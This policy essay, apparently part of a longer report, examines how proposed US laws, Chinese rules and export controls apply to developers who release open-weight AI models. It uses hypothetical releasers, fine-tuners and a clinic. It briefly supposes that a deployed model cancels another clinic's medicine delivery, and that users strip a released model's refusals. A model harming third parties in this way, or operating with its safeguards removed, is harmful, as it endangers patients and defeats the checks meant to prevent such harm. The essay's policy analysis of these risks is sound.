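Many releasers also fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. A model that uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, would need about 450 trillion training tokens to reach it, about 30 times what DeepSeek used. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3261, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. Open-weight models often come from smaller companies and are behind the frontier.

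### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered several versions of these rules. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first included frontier rules in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered the workforce and technical standards. In July 2026 they introduced the rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support, so the details below, which come from the July text, may change.

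The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" almost exactly as California does. Under the act, if a developer first sells access to a model and later publishes the weights, the publication is a "substantial modification" when it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must then publish a new report no later than the release of the weights.

This would have mattered for a release like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai offered as a service for two weeks before publishing the weights. If the model had been above the bill's threshold, Z.ai would have had to report once at launch and probably again when it published the weights. The second report would have had to include the results of any new risk assessment made under Z.ai's safety framework, although the company could have removed details that might endanger the public. Outsiders would then have known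 more about why Z.ai considered the weights safe to release.

The bill divides developers into three groups. All of them must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit |
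| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a licensed outside organisation assess whether its precautions are adequate |

A could perform almost all of these duties without knowing who deploys its model. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, so Clinic D could report a disaster directly even if it had never heard of A.

Some of the bill's wording could give developers of open-weight models a reason to choose more permissive licences, though. It counts any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, while California's version requires a death or injury. If A uses the MIT licence, it has authorised every modification and has nothing to report. If A's licence forbids people to remove the safeguards, A could have to report each stripped copy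 it learns about within 72 hours. The sponsors probably had thieves in mind rather than licensees, and could fix the problem by limiting the rule to weights that the developer has not published.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves it unclear whether A may compare its model with other models. A model's help with a weapon counts only if that help is "not publicly available", so A might argue that its model adds nothing because anyone can already get the same help from another open-weight model. But a separate exception for public information covers only information available "from a source other than a foundation model", which suggests A can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model would give it too. If regulators read the bill this way, it would help prevent risk from building up through small increases.

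The rules for the outside organisations could make them cautious about open weights. An organisation can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be too risky. It can defend itself by showing that it recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them. It can recommend such corrections to a closed model after release, but few would be adequate once weights have been downloaded, so the organisation would be safer raising its objections before publication.

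It would not have to object to every risky release, however, because precautions are acceptable under the bill if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A could count the benefits of open release, such as letting hospitals keep patient records in the building. It is much less clear how anyone would weigh those benefits against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack.

The computing power that counts towards the threshold includes the original training and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies". If B fine-tunes a model that A trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, B has arguably produced a model above the threshold. B would then have to publish a report or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The more natural reading is that B must have used that much computing power itself. California's SB 53 makes this clearer, and Congress could settle the matter by copying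 its wording.

The government could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, as a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) confirms. It could exempt models that had become routine, but it could not add an open-weight model that had become dangerous with less computing power, so the bill answers only half of the criticism of SB 1047's threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below the EU's threshold as having systemic risk.

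### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

By early December 2026 Congress had two stronger proposals, neither of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

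Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This is the heaviest burden considered here, but a developer can meet it without knowing who will deploy the model. Prior approval also works better for open weights than most later controls, because the government decides while the developer still has the only copy. But if evaluators test only the version that refuses dangerous requests, they could approve a model that becomes dangerous a day after release, once someone removes the refusals.

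The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced the proposal on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the proposal's sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to the Targeted News Service.

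The proposal also includes emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. For open-weight models, these powers are most useful in the days before release, because no order could stop D's copy afterward.

Hashim and colleagues think the Act's biggest weakness is the delay before most of its measures take effect. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so by then people could have downloaded open models much more capable than today's best closed systems.

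The draft's liability rule could affect releasers more than any reporting duty. According to Hashim and colleagues, it makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose D connects its copy to its ordering system, and the model cancels another clinic's medicine delivery. The other clinic is a third party, and nobody intended the cancellation. The gang that uses A's model to defraud patients is a different case, because the gang intends the fraud.

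The rule's effect on A depends on whether B's fine-tuned version still counts as one of A's models. Critics claim that the draft covers later fine-tuned versions. If it does, A could be liable for a mistake that B introduced, even though A has never seen the software and cannot find the clinic that uses it.

That kind of liability doesn't require A to know who D is before the accident, since the injured party would identify D in its claim. But A would struggle to predict the cost. An insurer would want to know how many clinics use the model and whether a doctor checks its output, and A has no reliable data on either. A could lower the risk by testing its model more carefully, but not by supervising B or D.

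There are still good arguments for some liability. If A's original model makes the same mistake under the same conditions, A was in the best position to find it before release, and making only D pay would give A less reason to look. If the mistake appears only after B's fine-tuning, B should bear more of the cost. A court could find out by testing both versions, if B's file and D's records still exist. Congress could make releasers liable for faults in the weights they publish and modifiers liable for the faults they add.

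That would still leave difficult cases. If a modifier's fine-tune removes a safeguard and exposes a dangerous ability that A put in the model, both A and the modifier contributed to the harm. The case against A is stronger if it never tested the model without its safeguards.

### Exemptions and safe harbours

Unlike the MONITOR Act, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models exempts American open models. An exemption spares small developers the cost of review and helps American models compete with Chinese ones.

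Critics have a good case against the exemption from pre-release review. Developers can review a model before release without knowing who will deploy it, so the usual argument that releasers cannot meet a duty doesn't apply. The exemption also removes a check on releases that developers cannot reverse.

The competitive argument would be a better reason for a quick review than for no review. A two-week review would have fitted into the delay Z.ai chose, and would hardly have affected a model's chances against competitors.

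A safe harbour is a narrower form of relief that protects a developer from some kinds of liability if it meets certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed one, and legislators have tried others. Whether a safe harbour suits open release depends on its conditions. One that requires A to monitor its users is useless to A, but A can qualify without knowing who D is if it only has to test the model, publish the results and maintain a public list of known faults.

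Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, comes close to the second kind. It would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors make when using the developers' products. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and design specifications, document known limitations for those professionals, and update the documentation within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure.

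Under such a rule, A could keep its protection by publishing a warning about misread doses, if public documentation is enough. D's doctors might never see the warning, but A could still be protected if a patient were injured.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits if a private body had certified the model. But if A releases a certified model, B adapts it for medical use and C compresses B's version, nobody has certified the model that C produces. A fair rule might protect A against claims about faults that B or C added, and require B and C to get their own versions certified before they are protected.

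### China's rules for public services

Many leading releasers are Chinese, and China's main rules on generative AI focus on service providers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

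If A is a Chinese company with a public chatbot, it has duties as the chatbot's operator, which depend on its own users, whom it can observe. The measures would probably not cover a hospital in Shanghai that uses A's weights only for its internal notes, or clinic D in another country.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 gives part of the responsibility to companies that build on a model. A company offering a public service based on someone else's foundation model should use one that the authorities have registered. This suits open-weight models, because the company can check a public register without the original developer knowing. But the original model's registration shows little about how later fine-tuning has changed it.

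China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, warns that faults in an open base model can spread to the models people build on it. The framework is non-binding guidance, so by itself it does not give A a duty to find those people.

### Export controls

Export controls depend heavily on knowing the recipient. An exporter applying for an American licence normally has to say who will receive the goods or technology and what they will use it for. A developer cannot name everyone who will download openly released weights. It could block downloads from certain countries, but someone elsewhere could pass the weights on.

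American export controls mostly avoid this problem because they don't cover published technology and software. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not weights that were already public. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Oddly, this can mean that a company needs permission to send weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. This has some logic, since controlling information that anyone can download would achieve little. But that reasoning applies only after publication, so it doesn't show that a government should ignore the decision to publish.

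Closed developers can obey a sudden order, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but an order to A would come too late for copies already downloaded. A government that wanted to control open weights would therefore have to act before release, and a licensing rule would amount to a ban for A unless the licence allowed worldwide publication. Such a rule might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for publishing encryption source code violated free speech rights. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. Whether model weights count as speech is even less certain, because people can't read them the way they read source code.

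The encryption rules that followed show how a duty can be adapted to unknown recipients. Publishers had to email the government the internet address of their code rather than name everyone who might download it. For years the rules also stated that posting the code publicly did not by itself amount to knowledge of a prohibited export or create a duty to investigate. A similar rule for powerful open-weight models could require A to notify a regulator some weeks before release and attach its worst-case test results. The regulator would learn nothing about clinic D, but it could question A while the weights were still private.
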